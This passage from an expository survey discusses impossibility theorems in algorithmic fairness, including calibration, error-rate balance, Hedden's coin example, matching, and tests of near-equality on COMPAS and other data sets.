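Separation requires both groups to have the same error rates, so the difference between the shares flagged equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). In the last version of the example, both groups have an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 25%. The tool flags 50% of the first group and 37.5% of the second, a gap of 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percentage points. The gap closes only if the tool flags people with the outcome exactly as often as people without it.

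Separation and sufficiency conflict for the same reason as the conditions in the theorem for risk scores. If a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each value with the rate of the outcome among people who have that value produces a calibrated score. If the original score also satisfies separation, the new score has the same average in both groups among people with the same outcome. By the theorem, the new score must then be a perfect predictor.

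| Pair | What satisfies both when base rates differ |
|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | Nothing |
| Independence and separation | Only predictions that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only perfect predictions |

Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, considers another measure, the number of people a tool flags divided by the number who have the outcome. Thorndike had proposed this ratio for tests in 1971. By ProPublica's counts, the ratio for COMPAS was 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. Miconi proves that a tool that produces both false positives and false negatives can equalise at most one of three things across groups, which are this ratio, the error rates and the predictive values.

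A tool can still match individual rates from different criteria. In the first two rows of the example, the groups have the same PPV, the same FNR and the same ratio of flags to outcomes. They differ in their false positive rates and in the share of unflagged people who have the outcome, which is 25% in the first group and 8.3% in the second. Miconi also warns against using these results to excuse obvious injustice. Every imperfect tool will look biased on some measure, but a particular disparity may still be more than a mathematical artefact.

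### The accounting identity

These theorems show that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive an equation for the total size of the failures. The equation applies to scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, even if they are not calibrated within each group.

They measure two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' rates of the outcome among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Each difference gets a weight, which is the share of the population it concerns, multiplied by the first group's share of those people and by the second group's share of them. The identity is

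miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence.

The mean squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. The difference in group prevalence is the first group's share of the people whose outcome is 1, minus its share of the people whose outcome is 0. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

In the example with two groups of 400, the first group supplies 200 of the 300 people with the outcome (66.7%) and 200 of the 500 people without it (40%). The difference is 0.267. To turn the original predictions into calibrated scores, give each flagged person a score of 0.75 and everyone else 0.15, which are the overall rates of the outcome. The mean squared error is then 0.15, and the budget is 0.15 × 0.267 = 0.04. Here is how the budget divides before and after someone raises the second group's false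 positive rate to 25%, with the scores recalculated:

| | Original predictions | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.179 |
| Imbalance | 0.015 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Total | 0.040 | 0.048 |

Equalising the error rates removes the imbalance, but miscalibration rises by more than imbalance falls, because the predictions have become less accurate.

The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. It has three steps:

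1. The covariance between group and outcome equals miscalibration plus the covariance between group and score.
2. The covariance between group and score equals imbalance plus d times the covariance between group and outcome. Here d is the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it.
3. Combining these, the total unfairness is (1 − d) times the covariance between group and outcome. For a calibrated score, 1 − d equals the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome. The covariance between group and outcome, divided by that same variance, is the difference in group prevalence.

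Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows directly. If there is no miscalibration and no imbalance, the right-hand side must be zero, so either the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, since a more accurate score has a smaller budget. This is true of the total, but a smaller total doesn't guarantee that the disparity someone is worried about has shrunk. As they acknowledge, differences in opposite directions cancel out, so 0.10 of unfairness against one group and 0.06 against the other also add up to 0.04. And because the total is weighted, even a large difference in the treatment of a group that is only 2% of the population adds little to it.

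They tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard data sets, covering income, credit and bank marketing. In one experiment, they trained four kinds of model on a growing number of features. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell and stayed close to the predicted value. Since the identity follows from algebra, this mainly confirms that it remains a good approximation when researchers estimate the quantities from limited data.

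The second experiment is more informative, because we cannot use algebra alone to predict how existing fairness methods will divide the total unfairness between the two kinds. Elzayn and Goldin tried nine methods from two software libraries, and also trained models with a direct penalty on imbalance. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other, and they tended to raise the total by making predictions less accurate. On some data sets, however, penalising imbalance among people with the outcome also reduced it among people without the outcome. On COMPAS, it reversed the direction of the imbalance among people without a new arrest.

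### When the outcome is not yes or no

The conflict can disappear when the outcome has more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give an abstract example, restated here with incomes to make it easier to follow. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. A program's only input is whether a person is in the upper or lower half, and it predicts the average for that half, $75,000 or $25,000. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to income.

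Among people with a prediction of $75,000, both groups earn $75,000 on average, so the predictions are calibrated within groups. People with the same income always get the same prediction, so the predictions are also balanced. Yet they are far from perfect, and the groups' average incomes differ, at $70,000 and $30,000.

The conflict returns if someone uses the same predictions about the same people to judge who earns more than $60,000. Among people who earn less than that, the program places 64% of the first group in the upper half, but only 2% of the second group. The yes-or-no outcome doesn't show that most of the people counted as errors in the first group earn between $50,000 and $60,000.

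Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the conflict remains under two conditions. One is that a group's share of the population steadily rises or falls as the outcome increases. The other is that average predictions never differ by more than the outcomes do. The income example violates the second condition, because two people earning $49,000 and $51,000 get predictions $50,000 apart. In practice, predictions usually vary less than outcomes, but whether they meet this condition at every point depends on the model. The link with accuracy is looser than for yes-or-no outcomes, and a more accurate model can have a larger budget.

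### The Pokémon theorem

Smola and Smola argue that a developer cannot certify that a system is fair by satisfying a finite list of criteria, even if those criteria are compatible with one another. They call this result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all".

In this framework, a criterion takes some quantity that depends on a person's data and compares its average in the two groups. The quantity could be the person's income, or 1 if a program approves their loan and 0 if it does not. By the theorem, if the groups' data differ in any way and satisfy every criterion on a finite list, they violate some other criterion.

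Suppose the list contains only average income. Everyone in one group earns $50,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $80,000. The averages match, but the share of people earning under $30,000 differs. Adding that share to the list would reveal this difference, but the groups could still differ in other ways.

A counting argument shows that if the data can take infinitely many values, two groups can meet every criterion on a finite list and still differ. Given m criteria, we divide the possible data into m + 2 regions. We start with two identical groups, then change how many members of the second group fall in each region. The m + 2 changes must add up to zero and leave each criterion's average the same, which makes m + 1 conditions. Because there are more unknowns than equations, some set of changes makes the groups differ while still meeting every criterion. If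 the data can take only d values, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to establish that the groups are identical.

A short list of criteria may still detect most of the difference between groups in practice. Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared difference remained after the data satisfied a list of general-purpose criteria. Reducing the remainder to 10% took 2 criteria on COMPAS, 12 on a US income data set and 30 on Californian census data. A single criterion designed around the actual difference between the groups left between 0.6% and 4.2%, roughly what estimation error alone would leave.

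Smola and Smola call their theorem the source of the classical impossibility results, but the conflicts above do not depend on the long lists of conditions in their argument. They reason that certifying independence or separation requires infinitely many conditions, such as equal rates at every possible cut-off, and that certifying any two of the three notions then leads to the conflicts. However, Chouldechova's conflict requires only three equalities, and Smola and Smola's own proofs for two of the three pairs use only averages.

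### Fair features

If differences in the data cause the conflict, a developer could try to change the data. Fair representation learning converts each person's record into new features that hide the person's group, in the hope that any model trained on them will be fair. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features that satisfy both independence and separation carry no information about the outcome, so the two criteria conflict for a model's inputs as well as its predictions.

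They also calculate how much information features can keep if they satisfy the criteria only partly. For yes-or-no decisions, the limit is

1 − FNR − FPR ≤ (gap in shares flagged + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The left-hand side measures how well the decisions distinguish people with the outcome from people without it. In the example with equal error rates, it is 0.5. The gap in shares flagged is 0.125 and the gap in base rates is 0.25, so the right-hand side is also 0.5. Because the two sides are equal, the tool is as informative as it can be given its disparities.

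Most existing methods fall short of this limit. Smola and Smola trained three kinds of fair-feature model on three data sets, and most of the results were well below it. A simpler approach, which chooses cut-offs separately for each group, reached the limit as long as it kept error rates equal. Much of the information loss in the fair-feature methods was therefore unnecessary for fairness.

The impossibility also depends on requiring both independence and separation. If the developer gives up independence, which many researchers reject as a requirement, features can satisfy separation and still be informative.

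### Whether every difference is unfair

Under the Pokémon theorem, any difference between the groups' data violates some criterion. Men and women differ in average height, so a criterion that compares average height would fail for almost any data set that records it. But this difference wrongs no one if a bank ignores height when it makes loans. Smola and Smola acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

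The theorem is therefore a much smaller problem for certifying fairness than it first appears. It shows that a finite list cannot certify that two groups are alike. That would prevent a finite list from certifying fairness only if fairness required the groups to be alike, and there is little reason to believe it does. Their being alike would not be enough for fairness either, since a system can wrong everyone equally.

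The earlier theorems are harder to dismiss because they concern specific criteria that people have defended with reasons, as both sides did in the COMPAS dispute. But these theorems show only that the criteria conflict. To conclude that every imperfect predictor is unfair when base rates differ, one must also show that fairness requires all of the conflicting criteria. If fairness does not require equal error rates, for example, a calibrated score with unequal error rates may not wrong anyone.

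## The view that a fair predictor may break most of the criteria

The impossibility theorems do not settle whether fairness requires any of the conflicting criteria. One way to find out is to check which criteria an obviously fair predictor meets. If it fails one, fairness cannot require that criterion. People disagree too much about whether real predictors are fair for this to work, so Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* uses an imaginary one that predicts coin tosses.

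### People, coins and rooms

Everyone in a population gets a coin at random. The coins have different chances of landing heads, and each coin's label gives its true chance. People then go at random into room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the number on each person's label as their risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

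To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Suppose the coins and rooms turn out as follows.

| | People | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, label 0.75 | 12 | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| Room A, label 0.125 | 8 | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| Room B, label 0.6 | 10 | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| Room B, label 0.4 | 10 | Tails | 4 | 6 |

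The base rate is 10 out of 20 in both rooms, but the predictor still breaks most of the criteria:

- The false positive rate is 3 out of 10 in room A and 4 out of 10 in room B.
- The false negative rate is 1 out of 10 in room A and 4 out of 10 in room B.
- The positive predictive value is 9 out of 12 (75%) in room A and 6 out of 10 (60%) in room B.
- The predictor expects heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B, so demographic parity fails.
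- Among people whose coins land heads, the average score is (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.69 in room A and (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 in room B.

The predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list. It must satisfy the other, calibration within groups, because every score is the coin's true chance of landing heads. The positive predictive values differ even though the scores are calibrated, because coins predicted to land heads have a score of 0.75 in one room and 0.6 in the other.

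The impossibility theorems apply to groups with different base rates, so they do not explain these failures. A predictor that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions here, but it would ignore the labels. Elzayn and Goldin's "total unfairness budget" is zero in this example because the differences between the rooms cancel out. The average score is 0.17 higher in room A among people whose coins land heads and 0.17 lower there among people whose coins land tails.

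Hedden argues that the predictions would still not be unfair to anyone on the basis of their room if we added prizes and penalties that depended on them. This answers the objection that guesses about coins cannot be unfair because they affect nobody. The same holds for real borrowers. Suppose a predictor gives each borrower their true probability of default, and someone then assigns the borrowers to rooms at random. Some may be in debt because of past injustice, but the predictor does not wrong anyone on the basis of their room.

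Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only criterion on the list that fairness might require, though he doubts that it is enough. It can also conflict with the idea that a predictor should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The scores can then be calibrated within groups only if the predictor takes each person's room into account. Hedden would rather allow this than give up calibration.

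### Infra-marginality

The error rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict than most of those in room A. Room B's coins all have close to an even chance of landing heads, so any predictor will often be wrong about them. The problem of infra-marginality is that an error rate is an average over everyone, including people whose scores are far from the cut-off, so it can differ between the rooms even though the predictor uses the same cut-off in both.

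Ian Ayres discussed the problem in 2002 in research on policing, and Corbett-Davies and Goel brought it into the debate about algorithms in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). As Hedden describes their view, a fair predictor treats marginal cases alike, so the least suspicious Black person it flags should be as suspicious as the least suspicious white person it flags.

Error rates can change even if the predictor treats every individual as before. Suppose 20 more people join room B, all with coins labelled 0.05. One of these coins lands heads and 19 land tails, and the predictor predicts tails for all of them. The false positive rate in room B falls from 40% to 14% (4 out of 29), well below the rate in room A. Police could lower a risk tool's false positive rate in the same way, without making anyone better off, by arresting many more people who pose little risk.

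Therefore, neither a gap in false positive rates nor infra-marginality proves whether COMPAS held Black and white defendants to the same standard. To check, we would need to know each defendant's true risk, and nobody does. Hedden acknowledges that people always dispute which real cases are marginal, because they disagree about which facts a prediction should use. He also expects real groups with equal base rates to have more similar distributions of risk than his two rooms do.

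### Whether people are like coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They accept that Hedden's predictor is fair, but argue that it is a different kind of predictor from a machine-learning system. We can learn about one coin by tossing it a thousand times, whereas a machine-learning system has to predict what a person will do from data about other people. They argue that the criteria might therefore still be necessary for systems that judge people by what others have done.

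In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher answers by changing the example slightly. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, and all the coins in a batch have the same chance of landing heads. Each person's label is based on how other coins in the batch have landed. Suppose also that the predictions decide who gets a scarce resource that society has chosen to distribute by lottery. The predictions now rely on data about others and have real consequences, but the error rates can still differ without any unfairness.

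In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) sympathise with a related objection, that Hedden's predictor knows the objective chances. Nobody knows the objective chance that a defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. Nielsen and Stewart suspect that this makes the coin example different in kind from the cases to which the criterion of equal error rates is supposed to apply, but they leave the detailed argument for another time.

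Neither reply seems to justify equal error rates as a general requirement. Infra-marginality arises wherever one group has more hard cases than another, whether the probabilities come from labels or from data. But the replies are right that a score learned from data, unlike the labels in the coin example, can be wrong, and more wrong for one group than for another. In Hedden's rooms, we know the labels are correct, so the gap in error rates isn't a sign of unfairness. With a real system, the same gap might come from harder cases or from worse predictions.

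### Belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration matters mainly for what we should believe, whereas fairness is usually about what we do. What we should do depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Airports search people on slight suspicion, because missing a terrorist is far worse than searching an innocent traveller. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence, in keeping with the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court that applied Blackstone's standard only to white defendants would clearly be unfair.

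For this reason, Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS had a ratio of 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. It looks as if the tool gave less weight to wrongly flagging someone when the person was Black.

But the ratio has the same weakness as the error rates it is made from. In Hedden's example it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the predictor uses the same cut-off in both. Hellman accepts that the ratio depends on who is in each group. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, we would expect a fair court to release far more of them than usual. So Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that a tool relies on biased data or adds to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves.

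Hellman suggests making the tool more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to select which other facts to use. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. A tool that doesn't use race would have to give housing the same weight for both.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

Critics have also attacked calibration, the one criterion that Hedden kept. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration makes a judgement unfairly biased. He finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different, so he rejects calibration as a requirement for them too.

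This argument depends on an intuition that not everyone will share. Fleisher imagines a college admissions system in which 70% of men with a score of 7 graduate, but only 60% of women with that score do. An admissions committee that knew this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score. That seems like a fairness problem whether a program or a person gave the scores.

Even so, Fleisher thinks that fairness does not always require calibration. In one of his examples, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could mean poisoning a child, and treatment is relatively cheap, so the city's program gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so a score of 10 means a higher chance of lead for them than for white homeowners. The scores are not calibrated within groups, but Fleisher thinks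 nobody can reasonably complain. He says the same of a college that gives Black applicants higher scores to redress past injustice, although he acknowledges that affirmative action is controversial.

Hedden could reply that these scores are decisions. The city has decided to treat every house, whatever the chance that it contains lead. The college could keep a calibrated prediction of who will graduate and use a different cut-off for Black applicants. Hedden's claim is only about predictions, so these examples weaken it only a little. They still matter in practice, because many systems combine the prediction and the decision in a single number.

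There is less dispute that calibration alone is not enough for fairness. Fleisher describes an example from the philosopher Benjamin Eva in which a bank scores mortgage applicants only by zip code, to turn away Black applicants. If Black and white people in each area default at similar rates, the score can be calibrated within both groups and still be a tool of deliberate discrimination.

### People who belong to many groups

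The usual argument for calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot do this, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants each have a score of 0.6, and 60 of each group reoffend, so the score is calibrated by race. Suppose also that in both groups, 40 of the 50 younger defendants reoffend but only 20 of the 50 older ones do. A judge who sees a score of 0.6 for a 20-year-old could take it to mean a 60% risk or an 80% risk, and calibration by race gives the judge no reason to choose 60%.

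Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes with different rates of the outcome, and it is unclear which rate gives that person's probability. Hu adds that saying scores mean the same thing "on average" does not solve the problem, because we would still have to justify averaging over race rather than some other group.

Calibration within every possible group would avoid the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it. For example, people who scored 0.6 and later reoffended form a group whose reoffending rate is 100%, not 60%. This difficulty is easy to miss in the coin example because each label gives the coin's true chance of landing heads, so each person's score has a clear meaning.

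Hu's argument is convincing against the claim that a calibrated score determines what a judge should believe about an individual. Another reason to want calibration by race is that a tool that consistently overstates the risk posed by Black defendants could lead judges to jail more of them. This reason holds even if race is not the right reference class for anyone, but it concerns harm to a group, much like ProPublica's complaint about false positives. If this is the best argument for calibration, it is harder to justify giving calibration a special status. Hu thinks the reference class problem also affects other group criteria when people use them to judge fairness to individuals.

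### Matching

Other researchers have tried to change the criteria so that they no longer conflict. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) proposes comparing only people who are similar in relevant ways. Statisticians call this matching and use it to make observational data more like a controlled experiment.

Suppose a program flags everyone with a prior arrest. In each of two groups of 200 people, police later arrest 60% of those with prior arrests and 20% of those without. Prior arrests are more common in the first group. To match the groups, we drop 50 people with prior arrests from the first and 50 people without them from the second.

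| | With prior arrests | Without | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 100 | 100 | 33% | 25% | 60% |
| Second group | 50 | 150 | 14% | 50% | 60% |
| Either group after matching | 50 | 100 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

After matching, the groups have the same base rate and the conflict disappears. Any remaining difference would mean that the program treats similar people differently or that its predictions are more reliable for one group. But matching only changes which people are compared. In the full population, people in the first group who will not be arrested again are still more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in the second.

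In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) applied matching to the COMPAS data. They divided defendants into 18 types by sex, age band and number of prior offences (none, one, or more than one), then added or removed records until Black and white defendants had the same mix of types. Among people charged with battery, removing records reduced the combined gap in false positive and false negative rates from 36 percentage points to 24, and the gap in positive predictive value from 8 points to 5. Among people charged with theft, adding records reduced the combined gap in error rates from 30 points to 17, but the gap in positive predictive value rose slightly, from 3.5 points to 4.

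Matching removed just over a quarter of the disagreement between the two measures in the battery cases and about half in the theft cases. Beigang's theory implies that perfect matching would remove all of it. We can't tell from this test whether the theory is wrong, because the matching was so crude that a defendant with two prior offences counted as similar to one with twenty. Honenberger and colleagues got larger reductions by matching random pairs of defendants, but the resulting data were so unlike the original that they advise against using them. They are also unsure how much of the reduction comes from better comparisons and how much from new biases that matching introduced.

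Someone also has to decide which similarities are relevant. If police arrest Black people more readily, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same number of prior arrests may have behaved differently. Honenberger and colleagues point out that matching on prior record would then make a tool look fairer than it is. Plecko and Bareinboim face a similar choice in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They use causal analysis to place demographic parity and equal predictive values on a spectrum that depends on what counts as a "business necessity", a concept from US discrimination law.

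### Weaker forms of calibration

Eva proposed a criterion weaker than calibration, called base rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. If 50% of one group and 30% of another have the outcome, the first group's average score should be 0.2 higher. Every score that is calibrated within groups meets this criterion, but so do some uncalibrated scores, such as one that is 0.1 too high for everyone.

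Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that even this much weaker criterion conflicts with equal error rates. They use the version of equalized odds that compares average scores. As in the theorem for risk scores, p is a group's base rate, and y and x are the average scores of people with and without the outcome. The group's average score exceeds its base rate by

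p · y + (1 − p) · x − p = x − p · (x + 1 − y).

Base rate tracking requires this quantity to be the same in both groups, and equalized odds requires x and y to be the same. If the base rates differ, both criteria can hold only if x + 1 − y is zero. Since scores run from 0 to 1, x must then be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction.

Stewart and colleagues also considered a version that compares ratios, in which a group with twice the base rate should have twice the average score. They state that this version conflicts with equalized odds in the same way, but there is an exception. The earlier medical test, which never flags a healthy person and detects half of all cases in both groups, has equal error rates without being perfect. Its average score in each group is half the base rate, so the ratios match too. In general, the ratio version is compatible with equalized odds if everyone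 without the outcome gets a score of zero.

Nielsen and Stewart weaken calibration in a different way. Their criterion, spanning, requires a group's base rate to fall within the range of the group's scores. It rules out a tool that gives everyone in a group a score above 0.25 when only 25% of them have the outcome. Spanning is compatible with equalized odds. In their simplest example, each group has three people, and one person in the first group and two in the second have the outcome. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone without it scores 1/3. Average scores among people with the same outcome therefore match across the groups, and each group's base rate is within the range of its scores.

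Spanning allows this compatibility but requires very little of a predictor. A yes-or-no predictor meets it if, in each group, it flags at least one person and leaves at least one unflagged. Nielsen and Stewart admit that spanning is weak and easy to game on its own, but argue that a developer could not generally game it and equalized odds together. This is true if error rates must match exactly. If small differences are allowed, a developer could give everyone a score of 0.3, then in each group change one person's score to 0 and another's to 1. In groups of many thousands, the average scores would barely move, and this useless tool would pass both tests.

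Another option, which Stewart and colleagues attribute to Reich and Vijaykumar, is to require the risk score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no decisions based on it to have equal error rates across groups. This can give a judge an informative score while equalizing the burden of mistakes. But by Chouldechova's equation, when base rates differ, the decisions will still have different positive predictive values unless there are no false positives.

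### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence of whether a system is fair, and argues that it is a mistake to search for a criterion that fairness always requires. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a guilty person could have worn gloves and an innocent person could own the weapon. Similarly, unequal error rates can be evidence that a system is unfair, even though some fair systems have them. On this view, counterexamples like Hedden's coins are no reason to stop measuring error rates. Hedden also accepts that failing a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness, but Fleisher treats providing such evidence as the main purpose of the criteria.

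Conflicts between criteria are also less of a problem when they are treated as evidence, because evidence can conflict. Fleisher says that before using a criterion, we should work out what results a fair system would produce, given what we know about the circumstances and what morally matters. If we expect a fair credit score to be calibrated and we know that base rates differ, we should also expect unequal error rates, so we learn nothing new from finding them.

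Failing a criterion is weaker evidence of unfairness if fair systems often fail it too. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a tool is unfair, and that 90% of unfair tools would show a large gap in false positive rates. If only 10% of fair tools would show such a gap, finding one raises the probability of unfairness to 90%. If 80% of fair tools would show one, because one group has more hard cases, the probability rises only to 53%. Fleisher's account gives no general way to estimate these numbers, so two auditors could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a tool is fair.

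Fleisher thinks the unequal false positive rates of COMPAS, for example, are stronger evidence of unfairness than its calibration is of fairness, because they affect who is jailed needlessly. He also treats the difference in base rates as evidence of past or continuing injustice. Someone could accept all of this and still say it is evidence against the police and the wider society more than against the tool. Fleisher doubts that we can judge a tool separately from the society that uses it, whereas Hedden thinks we should.

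Treating criteria as evidence also helps explain why forcing a system to meet one can be pointless. A court could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by giving white defendants higher scores. On ProPublica's counts, this would wrongly flag about 320 more of them, and no Black defendant would benefit. Fleisher calls this "news management", because it changes the evidence of unfairness without changing what caused it. If a score is miscalibrated because of poor training data, correcting it is different, since that can remove the cause.

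A rival view is that each criterion is a strict requirement, but only in certain contexts. Michele Loi and colleagues give the example of a school that offers money to students who might otherwise drop out, and argue that its false positive rates should be equal across groups. Fleisher replies that the school might direct more of the money to Black students to redress past wrongs. The rates would then differ, but he thinks the program would still be fair. This example will not persuade people who reject affirmative action, but he argues that similar counterexamples are easy to construct in almost any context.

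### How much of the impossibility claim survives

None of these arguments refutes the impossibility theorems. Matching and spanning avoid the conflict by replacing at least one of the original criteria, and base rate tracking does not avoid it. A predictor can still satisfy several criteria together. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie set out to identify the largest sets of common criteria that a yes-or-no predictor can meet at once.

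The theorems give much weaker support to the conclusion that every imperfect predictor is unfair when base rates differ. That conclusion also requires an argument that fairness demands two conflicting criteria in the same case. Hedden's example is strong evidence against any general demand for equal error rates, and it is disputed whether fairness always requires calibration. Someone could still argue that a particular use, such as deciding whom to jail before trial, requires both equal error rates and calibration. That would be a real dilemma, but it would come from a moral judgement about jail as well as from the mathematics.

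## The view that near-equality is attainable and sufficient

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality between groups. Some researchers reply that few people need exact equality, and that a tool can come close to it on several conflicting criteria at once. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument and suggests that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the tool's use.

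Chouldechova's equation implies that a small difference in base rates requires only a small difference in error rates. In the earlier example, a tool had a positive predictive value of 75% and a false negative rate of 25% in both groups. If the first group's base rate were 30% instead of 50%, and the second group's were still 25%, the first group's false positive rate would be 10.7% instead of 25%, and the second group's would still be 8.3%. For every 1,000 people without the outcome in each group, the tool would then wrongly flag 24 more in the first group than in the second.

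This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' result about scores that nearly meet their conditions, which left open how much room "nearly" allows.

### The fairness region

Bell and colleagues define the "fairness region" as all the combinations of rates that keep every gap between two groups within a chosen tolerance. They derive a formula for its size when the rates are the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy. Let t be the tolerance and d the difference in base rates.

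1. A group's accuracy is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)(1 − FPR), where p is its base rate.
2. If none of the three gaps exceeds t, then subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the first group's FPR and FNR can differ by at most 2t/d.
3. Each possible pair of FPR and FNR is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The allowed pairs form a diagonal band with an area of 4t/d − 4t²/d². Once t reaches half of d, the band fills the square.

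With base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of 1 point allows 19% of the square, and a tolerance of 5 points allows 75%.

These percentages are less encouraging than they look. The band includes useless tools, such as a coin toss, which has error rates of 50% in both groups. Equal error rates are also easier to combine with equal accuracy than with equal predictive values. A tool with an FPR and an FNR of 20% in every group is right 80% of the time in each, whatever the base rates, so it meets all three conditions exactly.

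Bell and colleagues could not find a similar formula with PPV in place of accuracy, so they counted the solutions by computer, using only whole percentages. The total rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Bell and colleagues describe base-rate differences of 10 to 15 points as common in practice.

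### Tests with a fixed number of places

Many tools are used to fill a fixed number of places. For example, a school may be able to tutor only 50 pupils, no matter how many are at risk of failing. Bell and colleagues expected near-equality to be easier to reach when places are few, because a well-calibrated tool is right more often when it picks only the people with the highest scores.

They tested this on five data sets, covering Ukrainian exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes patients and a US population survey. In each test, a program looked for a selection of people in which 30% of the choices were wrong and each group's FPR, FNR and PPV were between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. Of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, 15 had such a selection for any number of places, 14 had one for some numbers, and 3 had none.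 Here are five of the results, with the highest group's odds of the outcome divided by the lowest group's:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Ratio of odds | Places, as a share of people, for which a selection exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| US income, by sex | 36% and 47% | 1.6 | Any |
| US travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 2.4 | 5% to 55% |
| Taiwanese loan default, by education | 11% to 25% | 2.9 | None |
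| Ukrainian exam in German, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | 3.9 | None |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90% and 45% | 11 | 5% to 10% |

The gap in base rates between groups is similar for travel time (21 points) and the German exam (18 points). Near-equality was harder to reach for the exam because its odds ratio is higher, and Chouldechova's equation depends on the odds.

The diabetes result is surprising, since it has by far the highest ratio of odds. A weakness in the test probably explains it. When a program has few places, any tool misses nearly everyone in need, so the false negative rates are close to 100% in every group and their ratio is close to 1. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a program has 52 places. The tool picks 15 people correctly and 5 wrongly from the first group, and 24 correctly and 8 wrongly from the second. The PPV is 75% and the FPR is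 1% in both groups. The false negative rates are 97% and 88%, which is within the tolerance. But a person in need has a 3% chance of getting a place in the first group and a 12% chance in the second, which few people would call nearly equal.

The tests also leave out the hardest part of the job, which is predicting outcomes. The program searched for a fair selection using the actual outcomes, which a real tool would not have. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that fair selections exist, and that they left open how to find a model that makes them.

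They expected near-equality to be harder for finer groups, such as Black women, because base rates differ more between them. On the US survey, when they grouped people by race and sex instead of race alone, the range of workable places shrank for one outcome, grew for two and stayed the same for two. A selection that is fair to the finer groups should be roughly fair to the broader ones too, so the ranges are probably imprecise.

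### Earlier tests of the cost in accuracy

Bell and colleagues drew on earlier experiments with real policy problems. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four programs with limited capacity. A Kansas county wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail, and San Jose had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth, a hypothetical program, would help 1,000 school fundraising appeals.

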